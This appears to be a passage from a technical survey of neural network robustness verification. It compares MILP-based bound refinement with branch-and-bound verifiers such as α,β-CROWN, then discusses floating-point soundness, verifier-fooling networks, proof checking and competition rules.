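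The benefit of a solver call depends on which quantity it bounds. In this example, calls on the hidden neurons would not help because their bounds are already exact, but a single call on the output is enough to decide the certification question. A hidden-neuron call accounts for the dependence between earlier neurons, but it passes on only the bounds l and u. Any dependence between that neuron and others in its layer is lost unless the final problem also contains binary variables for the earlier ReLUs. This is a reason to save part of the solver budget for the margin, as Hybrid MILP does.

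A verifier could also use the solver to bound sums and differences of neurons, then build joint relaxations from the results. This would keep some of the dependence that separate bounds lose, but it would take far more solver calls. For a layer of 100 neurons, bounding each neuron separately takes 200 calls, and bounding the sum and difference of every pair would take another 19,800. This helps explain why kPoly gets such bounds from back-substitution.

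## Solver refinement compared with branch and bound

Like a MILP solver, branch-and-bound verifiers search through the on/off cases of ReLUs, but they bound each case with fast linear propagation instead of an LP. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, won the annual neural network verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It usually runs one large search for each rival class, whereas solver refinement makes one or two small solver calls for each hidden neuron.

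### Tunable slopes and split constraints

CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below by either z or 0. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 also stays below the ReLU's graph, so a verifier can adjust the slope to get the best final bound. The network from the previous section with two identical neurons, y = max(0, x) − max(0, x), shows the effect. For a lower bound on y, the verifier replaces the first ReLU with its lower line, αx, and the second with its upper line, 0.5x + 0.5. The result is

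(α − 0.5)x − 0.5.

Over x in [−1, 1], this has a minimum of −1 if α is 0 or 1, and −0.5 if α = 0.5. The best bound an LP can give with the triangle relaxation is −0.5.

To improve the bound, the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits on the first ReLU and takes the case where that ReLU is on, so x ≥ 0 and the first output is exactly x. The lower expression is now 0.5x − 0.5, which is −1 at x = −1. That input belongs to the other case, but plain CROWN can't exclude it, so the bound is worse than before the split.

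*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) solves this problem with the kind of multiplier that GCP-CROWN later used for cuts. It subtracts βx from the expression, with β ≥ 0. The bound stays valid because x is never negative in this case. Setting β = 0.5 cancels x and restores the bound of −0.5. In a larger network, each split ReLU has its own β. With the best slopes and multipliers, the method gives the same bound as an LP with the same neuron bounds and split constraints.

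The bound is valid for every permitted α and β, so Wang and colleagues could stop after 20 steps of gradient ascent. The computation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do for many cases at once. On one GPU, they processed up to 4,096 cases in a batch for small convolutional networks, but only 8 for a large ResNet.

β-CROWN was faster than an earlier LP-based branch-and-bound verifier on 100 problems for a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per problem. The earlier verifier took 2,368 seconds on average and timed out on 36 problems, while β-CROWN took 118 seconds on average and timed out on 3.

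### Why the hidden-layer bounds usually stay fixed

In the example, the bound remains −0.5 after the split because the verifier still uses −1 and 1 as the second neuron's bounds. β-CROWN can tighten those too. To find the smallest value of the second neuron's pre-activation, which is also x, it minimises x − βx. With β = 1 this gives a lower bound of 0, so the second ReLU is on as well and the output is exactly 0. The same method settles the case where the first ReLU is off. The verifier therefore needs only two cases when it updates the neuron bounds, whereas with fixed bounds it also has to split on the second ReLU.

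Updating every neuron's bounds takes a lot of computation in a real network. Each hidden neuron can have its own slopes and multipliers for all the layers before it, so a network with L layers of d neurons has on the order of L²d² adjustable numbers. Wang and colleagues reduced this to L²d by sharing the slopes and multipliers among neurons in the same layer. They still found it too slow to recompute the bounds for every case, so β-CROWN optimises them once, before the first split, and then updates only the bounds of the neurons it splits on. The other bounds stay looser than necessary, but the verifier gets through many more cases.

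Even the single optimisation at the start reduced the average time on two CIFAR-10 networks, from 140 to 118 seconds on one and from 91 to 78 on the other. On a third, which was already easy, the time rose from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds.

A further test compared tighter neuron bounds with splitting on an MNIST network trained on attacked images. An LP without splits certified 0.5% of images with the loosest neuron bounds and 14% with bounds from the joint optimisation. β-CROWN with splitting certified 70.5%, and attacks showed that no verifier could certify more than 76.5%.

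### When more time stops helping

A branch-and-bound verifier can process more cases in proportion to its running time, but the number it has to process can double with each extra ReLU it splits on. If it has to split every remaining case at each level, 200 times as much time allows fewer than eight more levels, because 2⁸ = 256.

Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on a single CPU core and on a GPU, again with a limit of one hour. On one CIFAR-10 network, the GPU processed 26 times as many cases on average, but timeouts fell only from 4 to 3 out of 100.

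Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*. They ran α,β-CROWN on six networks with time limits of 200 to 450 seconds, and the problems it solved took an average of only 8 to 24 seconds, depending on the network. They then added a rule that simulates two levels of splits before choosing which ReLU to split. The rule saved 15% to 24% of the time on problems certified by branching, but it increased the number of problems solved only from 617 to 619 out of 1,072.

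On three of these networks, α,β-CROWN solved 83, 93 and 141 out of 200 problems. β-CROWN certified exactly as many in 2021 on networks with the same names. The images and settings may not have been identical, and α,β-CROWN's 2026 counts include any counterexamples found. Still, the match suggests that faster hardware and better splitting rules have helped little with the hardest images.

Refinement tightens hidden neurons' bounds before the search begins, which helps with every rival class and every later case. But the verifier has to make thousands of solver calls to do this, and many of them may not affect the result.

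### MILP bounds inside β-CROWN

β-CROWN can also use a MILP solver. For four small fully connected MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget computing hidden-layer bounds with Gurobi on 16 processor threads, then ran branch and bound from those bounds. Liao and colleagues call this version refined β-CROWN. On the 5×100 network, it certified 69.9% of the first 1,000 test images in 102 seconds on average, while PRIMA certified 51.0% in 159 seconds.

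β-CROWN's developers found this refinement very helpful on these networks but impractical on larger ones, so they kept it as an option for small networks and did not use an MILP solver in their other tests.

MILP solvers can also supply cutting planes, as in GCP-CROWN from Zhang and colleagues. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-B-Adv, cuts raised the share of images certified from 46.5% to 48.5%.

### Hybrid MILP on networks that are hard to verify

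Hybrid MILP first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds, or 30 seconds on the two larger hard networks. Only the images that this leaves undecided go on to partial MILP, which chooses its open ReLUs by solution-aware scoring. Liao and colleagues compared it with α,β-CROWN and refined β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each of seven networks:

| Network | ReLUs | ε | Classified correctly | Robust at most |
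|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 500 | 0.026 | 99% | 90% |
| MNIST 5×200 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 99% | 96% |
| MNIST 8×100 | 800 | 0.026 | 97% | 86% |
| MNIST 8×200 | 1,600 | 0.015 | 97% | 91% |
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 0.035 | 100% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 2/255 | 78% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 107,496 | 8/255 | 29% | 25% |

The last column excludes misclassified images and those with known counterexamples. The machine had a 32-core AMD processor, 256 GB of memory and two NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics cards. Partial MILP used 20 processor threads, while α,β-CROWN ran on the GPU with the settings its developers published for these networks.

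The next table shows the share of images that each verifier left undecided, with the average time per image:

| Network | α,β-CROWN, short limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 57%, 6.9 s | 50%, 1,026 s | 13%, 92 s | 13%, 46 s |
| 5×200 | 50%, 6.5 s | 46%, 930 s | 9%, 80 s | 8%, 71 s |
| 8×100 | 63%, 7.2 s | 58%, 1,163 s | 21%, 102 s | 15%, 61 s |
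| 8×200 | 56%, 6.8 s | 54%, 1,083 s | 16%, 83 s | 8%, 78 s |
| 6×500 | 51%, 16 s | 50%, 1,002 s | – | 10%, 402 s |
| CNN-B-Adv | 22%, 8.7 s | 20%, 373 s | – | 11%, 417 s |
| ResNet | 0%, 2 s | 0%, 2 s | – | 0%, 2 s |

The short limit is 30 seconds for 6×500 and CNN-B-Adv, and 10 seconds for the others. A dash means that Liao and colleagues report no result for refined β-CROWN, which they say can't scale to the two larger hard networks.

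On the five MNIST networks, extending the time limit to 2,000 seconds settled only one to seven more images per network. Using a solver on hidden neurons settled many more. On the 5×100 network, either form of refinement left 13 images undecided instead of 50 and took less than a tenth of the time.

Refined β-CROWN and Hybrid MILP are almost equally precise on the two networks with five layers. On the two with eight layers, Hybrid MILP left six and eight fewer images undecided than refined β-CROWN. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the full MILPs in refined β-CROWN, which can cover only some of the neurons as the network grows. Each network was tested on only 100 images, so a difference of one image on 5×200 means little. But refined β-CROWN's results agree with those on the first 1,000 images, where it left 12.7% to 20.0% undecided on the same four networks.

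The average runtimes understate how long partial MILP takes on a hard image. On 5×100, α,β-CROWN left 57 images undecided after its 10-second limit. If that first stage took 6.9 seconds on average, as it did when run alone, partial MILP took about 69 seconds for each remaining image. On CNN-B-Adv, the same calculation gives about 31 minutes for each of the 22 remaining images, and partial MILP settled half of them. On this network, Hybrid MILP took about as long overall as α,β-CROWN with the 2,000-second limit, but left 11% of images undecided instead of 20%.

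Liao and colleagues also looked for the largest ε that each method could certify for one image on the 6×500 network. α,β-CROWN reached 0.0467 within 10,000 seconds. The paper gives 1.054 for partial MILP, presumably a misprint for 0.1054, since the image has a counterexample at about 0.11. If so, partial MILP came close to the true limit, while α,β-CROWN reached less than half of it.

Two other branch-and-bound verifiers also left many cases undecided at the 2,000-second limit. MN-BaB left 50% undecided on 5×100 and 24% on CNN-B-Adv, and NNenum left 44% and 40%.

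### LayerABS against complete verifiers

Xu and colleagues also compared the complete version of LayerABS with MIPVerify, Marabou and β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound baseline. They used the same six networks, images and 2,000-second limit as in their test of its three stages. The table gives the number certified, then the number of timeouts:

| Network | LayerABS | MIPVerify | Marabou | β-CROWN on GPU |
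|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×50 | 75, 13 | 69, 20 | 39, 48 | 47, 53 |
| 5×80 | 78, 17 | 68, 30 | 37, 54 | 49, 51 |
| 6×100 | 82, 17 | 65, 34 | 38, 58 | 51, 49 |
| 9×100 | 84, 16 | 67, 33 | 30, 69 | 45, 55 |
| 10×80 | 89, 10 | 77, 23 | 45, 55 | 58, 42 |
| 9×200 | 75, 25 | 53, 47 | 38, 60 | 59, 41 |

LayerABS certified the most images on every network. MIPVerify beat β-CROWN on the five smaller networks but lost to it on 9×200, where the exact encoding is largest. LayerABS's lead over β-CROWN was also smallest on 9×200, where LayerABS certified 75 images in an average of 777 seconds and β-CROWN certified 59 in an average of 830 seconds.

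However, the baseline was weaker than it could have been. Xu and colleagues ran β-CROWN with its default settings, and it found no counterexamples on any network. LayerABS found 12 on 5×50, so at least 12 of β-CROWN's 53 timeouts on that network were on images that aren't robust. α,β-CROWN normally tries an attack before it starts the proof, which might have settled some of these images quickly. The number of images certified is therefore a fairer comparison than the number of timeouts, and LayerABS still certifies 16 to 39 more images.

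β-CROWN's times on the CPU and the GPU were nearly identical, for example 843.9 and 844.6 seconds on 10×80. Almost all of that time came from timeouts. In both runs, 42 images reached the limit, which accounts for 840 seconds of the average, and the other 58 took only about 7 or 8 seconds each. The average therefore says almost nothing about how much faster the GPU is. The two runs also certified almost the same number of images on every network, so any extra speed from the GPU did not settle the hard ones.

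The default settings are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Liao and colleagues used the developers' own settings and still found about half the images undecided on similar networks. But the comparison leaves out refined β-CROWN, the version its developers use for small fully connected networks. The comparison therefore shows that some use of a MILP solver helps on such networks, but not that LayerABS uses one better than refined β-CROWN does.

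### Where branch and bound does better

Branch and bound also does well on networks that weren't trained for easy verification. On ConvSmall, an ordinarily trained MNIST network, RefineZono had certified 179 of the first 1,000 test images and kPoly had certified 347. Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN certified 727 at the same ε, in an average of 7 seconds and without a MILP solver. Attacks showed that at most 732 could be robust, so better hidden-layer bounds could have added no more than five images.

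Branch and bound also works on networks that are too large for many solver calls. Davis and colleagues tested networks for CIFAR and TinyImageNet with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. On the TinyImageNet network, α,β-CROWN with its usual splitting rule solved 129 of 200 problems. The largest hard network tested with Hybrid MILP, CNN-B-Adv, has about two million parameters. Hybrid MILP also handled the much larger ResNet, but α,β-CROWN had already settled every image, which left none for partial MILP.

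The competition rewards this speed. The usual limit is 300 seconds, and Liao and colleagues point out that most problems in recent years could be solved within tens of seconds. MN-BaB came second in 2022, Marabou in 2023 and PyRAT in 2024, all behind α,β-CROWN. These rankings are good evidence of how verifiers perform on a broad set of problems within a few minutes, but weaker evidence of how they perform on a small, ordinarily trained network at a large ε, where a verifier may need much longer. NNenum, for example, came fourth in 2024 but left fewer images undecided than α,β-CROWN on 5×100.

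### Clip-and-Verify

Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, tightens hidden-layer bounds during the search without an external solver. Each split limits which inputs belong to a case. Back-substitution has already produced linear bounds on the neurons in terms of the inputs, so the verifier can turn the split into a linear constraint on the inputs and use it to tighten other neurons' bounds.

For example, let x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and suppose the verifier has split on a neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ + 1. In the case where its ReLU is off, x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. Another neuron computes

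w = x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5,

which has bounds of −2.5 and 3.5 over the original box.

Relaxed clipping uses the constraint to shrink the box. Since each input is at least −1, the other can be at most 0. Both inputs now lie in [−1, 0], which lowers the upper bound on w to 0.5. After shrinking the box once, the verifier can recompute the bounds of all neurons from their stored linear expressions.

Complete clipping uses the constraint directly. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting β(x₁ + x₂ + 1) from w can only increase it in this case, because the expression in brackets is never positive. The maximum of the result over the original box is

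|1 − β| + |2 − β| + 0.5 − β,

which is an upper bound on w. This function is made of straight pieces that meet at β = 1 and β = 2, the values where the coefficient of x₁ or x₂ becomes zero. Its values there are 0.5 and −0.5, and it rises again after β = 2. The best upper bound is therefore −0.5, so w's ReLU is also off and the verifier never has to split on it. Relaxed clipping would have left it unstable.

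For one constraint and n inputs, complete clipping finds the exact optimum by sorting at most n such points, which takes time proportional to n log n. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. *Clip-and-Verify* reports that this took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, about 880 times as long, to get bounds of similar accuracy, even when limited to ten steps of its LP algorithm.

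Relaxed clipping takes even less computation. In one example with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, rerunning full bound propagation could take 10 seconds per case, while recomputing the stored bounds over a smaller box took 0.3 seconds. Clipping reduced the number of cases by up to 96% on some problems. A reduction that large is not typical, but it shows how much unnecessary splitting loose hidden-layer bounds can cause.

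Marabou can also get neuron bounds from its own splits. Davis and colleagues had Marabou simulate a split, bounded the other neurons in both cases, and kept the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds. These bounds hold for every input, since each input belongs to one of the cases. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, fixing ReLUs this way cut the average time from 148 to 115 seconds, although Marabou solved 80 problems with or without it. The number solved did not change on another benchmark either.

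Exact solver calls are still useful alongside clipping, because clipping's linear expressions already contain the errors from relaxing earlier ReLUs, and a constraint from a split removes only some of those errors. A partial MILP encodes chosen ReLUs exactly, so it can give tighter bounds before the first split. A verifier could use both, computing MILP bounds at the start and then clipping in each case that splitting creates. But clipping weakens the evidence from older comparisons. Liao and colleagues ran their tests before the 2025 competition, and a current version of α,β-CROWN might leave fewer images undecided.

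### Matching the method to the network

The most useful sign that a problem needs refinement is how many images α,β-CROWN leaves unsettled after the first few seconds. If it settles most of them, a MILP solver has little left to improve. If many remain, a longer search often settles few of them, and solver calls on hidden neurons may be a better use of the time. Hybrid MILP keeps its first stage short for this reason. On the fully connected networks with 500 to 1,600 ReLUs, partial MILP took roughly one to two minutes per remaining image. It still helped on the larger networks, but took about 13 minutes per remaining image on 6×500 and about half an hour on CNN-B-Adv.

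Training a network for verifiability can make the choice between solver refinement and branch and bound unimportant. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet trained this way, Wang and colleagues found that CROWN certified 24.1% of images without any splitting, and attacks put the upper limit at 24.8%. No search or solver could therefore have certified more than another 0.7% of images. On the ordinarily trained 5×100 network, CROWN certified only 16.0% of images, although up to 84.2% could be robust.

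Such training lowers accuracy, so someone might still choose a more accurate network and accept slower proofs. Hybrid MILP certified about 51% of images on CNN-B-Adv, compared with 25% on the less accurate ResNet tested by Liao and colleagues. But the ResNet's proofs cover changes four times as large, so these figures don't show which training method is better at a given ε.

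## Numerical trust in the solver's bounds

The soundness arguments in earlier sections assume exact real-number arithmetic. Verifiers and solvers use floating-point numbers, often with 53 significant binary digits, and round after each operation. The error is usually tiny, but it depends on the order of the operations. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. A computer working from left to right gets 0, because the sum rounds back to 10²⁰. If it subtracts before adding 2020, it gets 2020.

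DeepZ accounts for floating-point rounding errors. Each coefficient in its expressions is a small interval instead of a single number. DeepZ rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and adds error terms because the order of additions can change the result. This makes DeepZ sound under floating-point arithmetic, which Singh and colleagues note was not true of Fast-Lin, another certifier they tested.

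Commercial LP and MILP solvers generally give no such guarantee, so refinement can lose the guarantee that DeepZ had. RefineZono keeps the larger of DeepZ's lower bound and the solver's. If the solver's bound is false, it lies above the neuron's true minimum and therefore above DeepZ's valid bound, so RefineZono always keeps the false one.

### Which errors make a bound false

When the solver computes a lower bound, it accepts points that violate a constraint by less than a small feasibility tolerance, such as one millionth, and binary variables that are almost 0 or 1. These extra points can only lower the minimum, so the bound may be looser but stays valid. The solver may also report a false counterexample, which the verifier can detect by running the network on it.

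Other errors can put the bound above the true minimum. An LP solver stops when no variable can lower the objective at a rate above the solver's optimality tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 10⁻⁶ and raising one variable would lower the objective by 5 × 10⁻⁷ per unit. The solver treats this rate as zero. If the variable could still rise by 100 units, the reported minimum is 5 × 10⁻⁵ too high.

Rounding can also raise the dual bound, which the solver computes as a weighted sum of constraints. Stopping the solver early is therefore guaranteed to be safe only in exact arithmetic.

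The most serious error occurs when a MILP solver wrongly discards a subproblem, for instance because rounding makes it look infeasible. If that subproblem contained the true minimum, the bound computed from the remaining subproblems may be far too high. The size of this error has no fixed relation to the solver's tolerances.

### A ReLU wrongly declared stable

A tiny error matters most when it changes the sign of a bound. Take an input x in [−1, 1] and a second-layer neuron with pre-activation

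z = max(0, x) − 10⁻⁷.

The true lower bound of the ReLU's input z is −10⁻⁷, which z reaches for every x ≤ 0. If the solver reports 10⁻⁷ instead, the verifier treats the ReLU as always on, encodes its output as z and drops the binary variable.

This encoding alone does little harm here, since it gives −10⁻⁷ where the true output is 0. Adding the false bound to later problems as the constraint z ≥ 10⁻⁷ is more dangerous, because it excludes every x below 2 × 10⁻⁷, slightly more than half of the inputs.

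Now suppose a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, −x) − 0.5, which has a true range of [−0.5, 0.5]. With the negative inputs excluded, its value is always −0.5, so even an error-free solver would mark its ReLU as always off. The error carries into every later layer, and the verifier can miss a counterexample at any negative x.

A solver with a feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁶ might readmit the missing inputs, because they violate the constraint by only 2 × 10⁻⁷. The tolerance would be too small if the error were larger, for example if the solver had reported 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁷.

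### The network as it runs

Even an exact bound may not hold for the deployed network, because the network rounds too. Verifiers usually assume that the network computes exact sums, but a real network's results depend on its hardware and software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. A better solver can't fix this, because the problem it solves describes a slightly different network from the deployed one.

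DeepZ's error terms account for rounding in both DeepZ's own calculations and the network's, but only for some implementations of the network. Jia and Rinard (2020) explain in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that such analyses cover programs that compute each weighted sum directly. Faster methods, such as the Winograd algorithm for convolutions, rearrange the arithmetic and need a separate analysis.

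### Demonstrated failures

Zombori and colleagues showed that the solver itself can be wrong. They built a small network in which two very large weights cancel and leave 1. Exact arithmetic and the network's order of addition both preserve the 1, but rounding inside the solver can lose it. They ran MIPVerify with three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, on 8,500 versions of this network. Every version had a counterexample, but all three solvers reported every time that none existed.

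They then added a similar structure to an MNIST classifier, so that a small change to one pixel would change the predicted digit. MIPVerify reported counterexamples for 4.38% of test images, the same as for the original classifier, when the correct figure was 100%.

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues randomly changed each weight by up to one billionth of its size, which disrupted the exact cancellation without changing the classifier's accuracy. Such a change disables the hidden structure about half the time. In a case where the structure still worked, MIPVerify now detected it for 98.3% of test images. The researchers expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

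Jia and Rinard exploited rounding errors in networks that nobody had tampered with. They changed the brightness of images until MIPVerify could only just certify them, then searched nearby for inputs that the network misclassified when run. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of computing convolutions, and found counterexamples in 16 of the 160 MNIST cases and 66 of the 160 CIFAR-10 cases. The Winograd algorithm, one of the five, accounted for 32 of the 82 counterexamples. Because they used images with margins close to zero, the results don't give an error rate for ordinary images.

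CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the altered ones. Its loose bounds acted as an accidental safety margin, which refinement would reduce. But this margin is not a reliable defence, because Jia and Rinard also designed a network that CROWN wrongly certified and found counterexamples with all five ways of computing convolutions.

### Safety margins and safe dual bounds

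The simplest remedy is to widen every solver bound by a small amount. In the example with z, a margin of 10⁻⁶ would change the reported lower bound from 10⁻⁷ to −9 × 10⁻⁷, so the ReLU would stay unstable and require one binary variable. But no fixed margin is safe for every network, since large weights can magnify a rounding error and a wrongly discarded subproblem can cause an error of any size. Jia and Rinard make the same objection to certifying an image at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999.

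A more rigorous method uses the solver's multipliers but not its reported bound. Suppose an LP minimises c·v subject to Av = b, where each variable in v has a finite range. For any vector of multipliers w, every feasible v satisfies

c·v = w·b + (c − Aᵀw)·v.

The verifier can bound the right side from below by giving each variable whichever end of its range makes its term smallest. This bound is valid for any w, so errors in the solver's multipliers can only loosen the bound. The verifier must also use directed rounding, which means rounding every step of this calculation in the safe direction.

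For example, suppose z = 3x, x lies in [1, 2], and an earlier analysis has proved that z lies in [−10, 10]. The true minimum of z is 3, and the ideal multiplier for the constraint z − 3x = 0 is 1. If the solver returns 0.999999, the formula gives

z = 0.000001z + 2.999997x ≥ −0.00001 + 2.999997 = 2.999987.

The bound is slightly loose but valid, even if the solver itself reported 3.0001.

For an LP, this takes roughly one extra pass over the constraints, so a verifier could apply it to every LP refinement. A MILP needs a safe bound for every subproblem, along with proof that the subproblems cover all cases and that any constraints the solver added are valid. This is difficult with commercial solvers because many of their internal steps are proprietary. Jia and Rinard considered directed rounding more practical than exact solving, but reported in 2020 that existing safe MILP solvers had limited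 performance and that nobody had applied them to neural networks.

Branch-and-bound verifiers need directed rounding too. The bounds in α,β-CROWN are valid for any permitted slopes and multipliers, so optimality tolerances are not a problem, but the program still computes the bounds in 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

### Exact arithmetic

An exact MILP solver stores numbers as fractions and never rounds. Jia and Rinard doubt this would be fast enough for neural networks. The verifier would also have to compute the constants l and u exactly, or at least round them safely, before the solver starts. Even then, the result would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which common deep learning software doesn't offer.

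Another option is to change the network so that rounding errors can't build up. If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes, exact products and sums are multiples of a known number. Rounding a computed result to the nearest multiple then removes any error smaller than half that number. Binarised networks, whose weights or activations take only two values, are an extreme case.

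### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also produce a proof for a separate, simpler program to check, which guards against programming mistakes as well as rounding errors. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, note that verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code and that researchers have repeatedly found soundness bugs in them.

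In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such proofs to Marabou. Each proof is a tree that records how Marabou split the problem by the states of its ReLUs. A leaf usually stores a Farkas vector, which is a list of multipliers that combines the constraints into a contradiction.

In their example, x₁ lies in [2, 3], x₂ lies in [−1, 1], and a neuron computes b₁ = x₁ − x₂. When its ReLU is off, b₁ ≤ 0. Multiplying the equation x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0 by −1 gives −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0. The left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so no input in these ranges turns the ReLU off. The checker only has to redo this sum, without searching for the multiplier.

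The researchers tested 180 problems on the ACAS Xu networks, and Marabou proved the property in 113 of them. The checker rejected 77 of more than 1.46 million leaves and accepted every leaf in 97 of the 113 proofs. They passed the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, a solver that uses more reliable arithmetic, and it confirmed in under 20 seconds per leaf that Marabou's conclusions were correct despite the incorrect proofs. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average.

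These proofs did not cover Marabou's preprocessing, and Isac and colleagues had to switch off several methods of tightening bounds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the checker also used floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a stronger checker, written in a language that also lets researchers prove the checker's mathematics correct.

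Large proofs are another obstacle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) removed unnecessary facts from proofs, reducing their size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but this added 7% to 20% to verification time. A similar proof for solver refinement would need a separate tree for every MILP bound it relied on. Partial MILP would help limit the size of these trees, since K open ReLUs produce at most 2ᴷ leaves.

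### What the competition checks

The annual verification competition does not yet require proofs of robustness. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. If verifiers disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. On most problems, a false claim of robustness could therefore go unnoticed if no other entrant found a counterexample.

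Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. Every problem in SoundnessBench has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug. Some of these counterexamples are hard for attacks to find. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas into networks, half with a counterexample and half without.

The organisers also found counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another, so they published a second set of results that accepted counterexamples within 10⁻⁶ of violating the property. In the main track, this raised the number of answers judged wrong or missing a valid counterexample from 62 to 495. The increase came entirely from claimed proofs, 382 of them from one verifier, SobolBox. PyRAT, whose developers describe it as sound under floating-point arithmetic, had two such answers, and α,β-CROWN had none. Some of these proofs may still be correct, because an input that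 almost violates a property doesn't disprove it.

Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced similar procedures for the following year. Kaulen and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.
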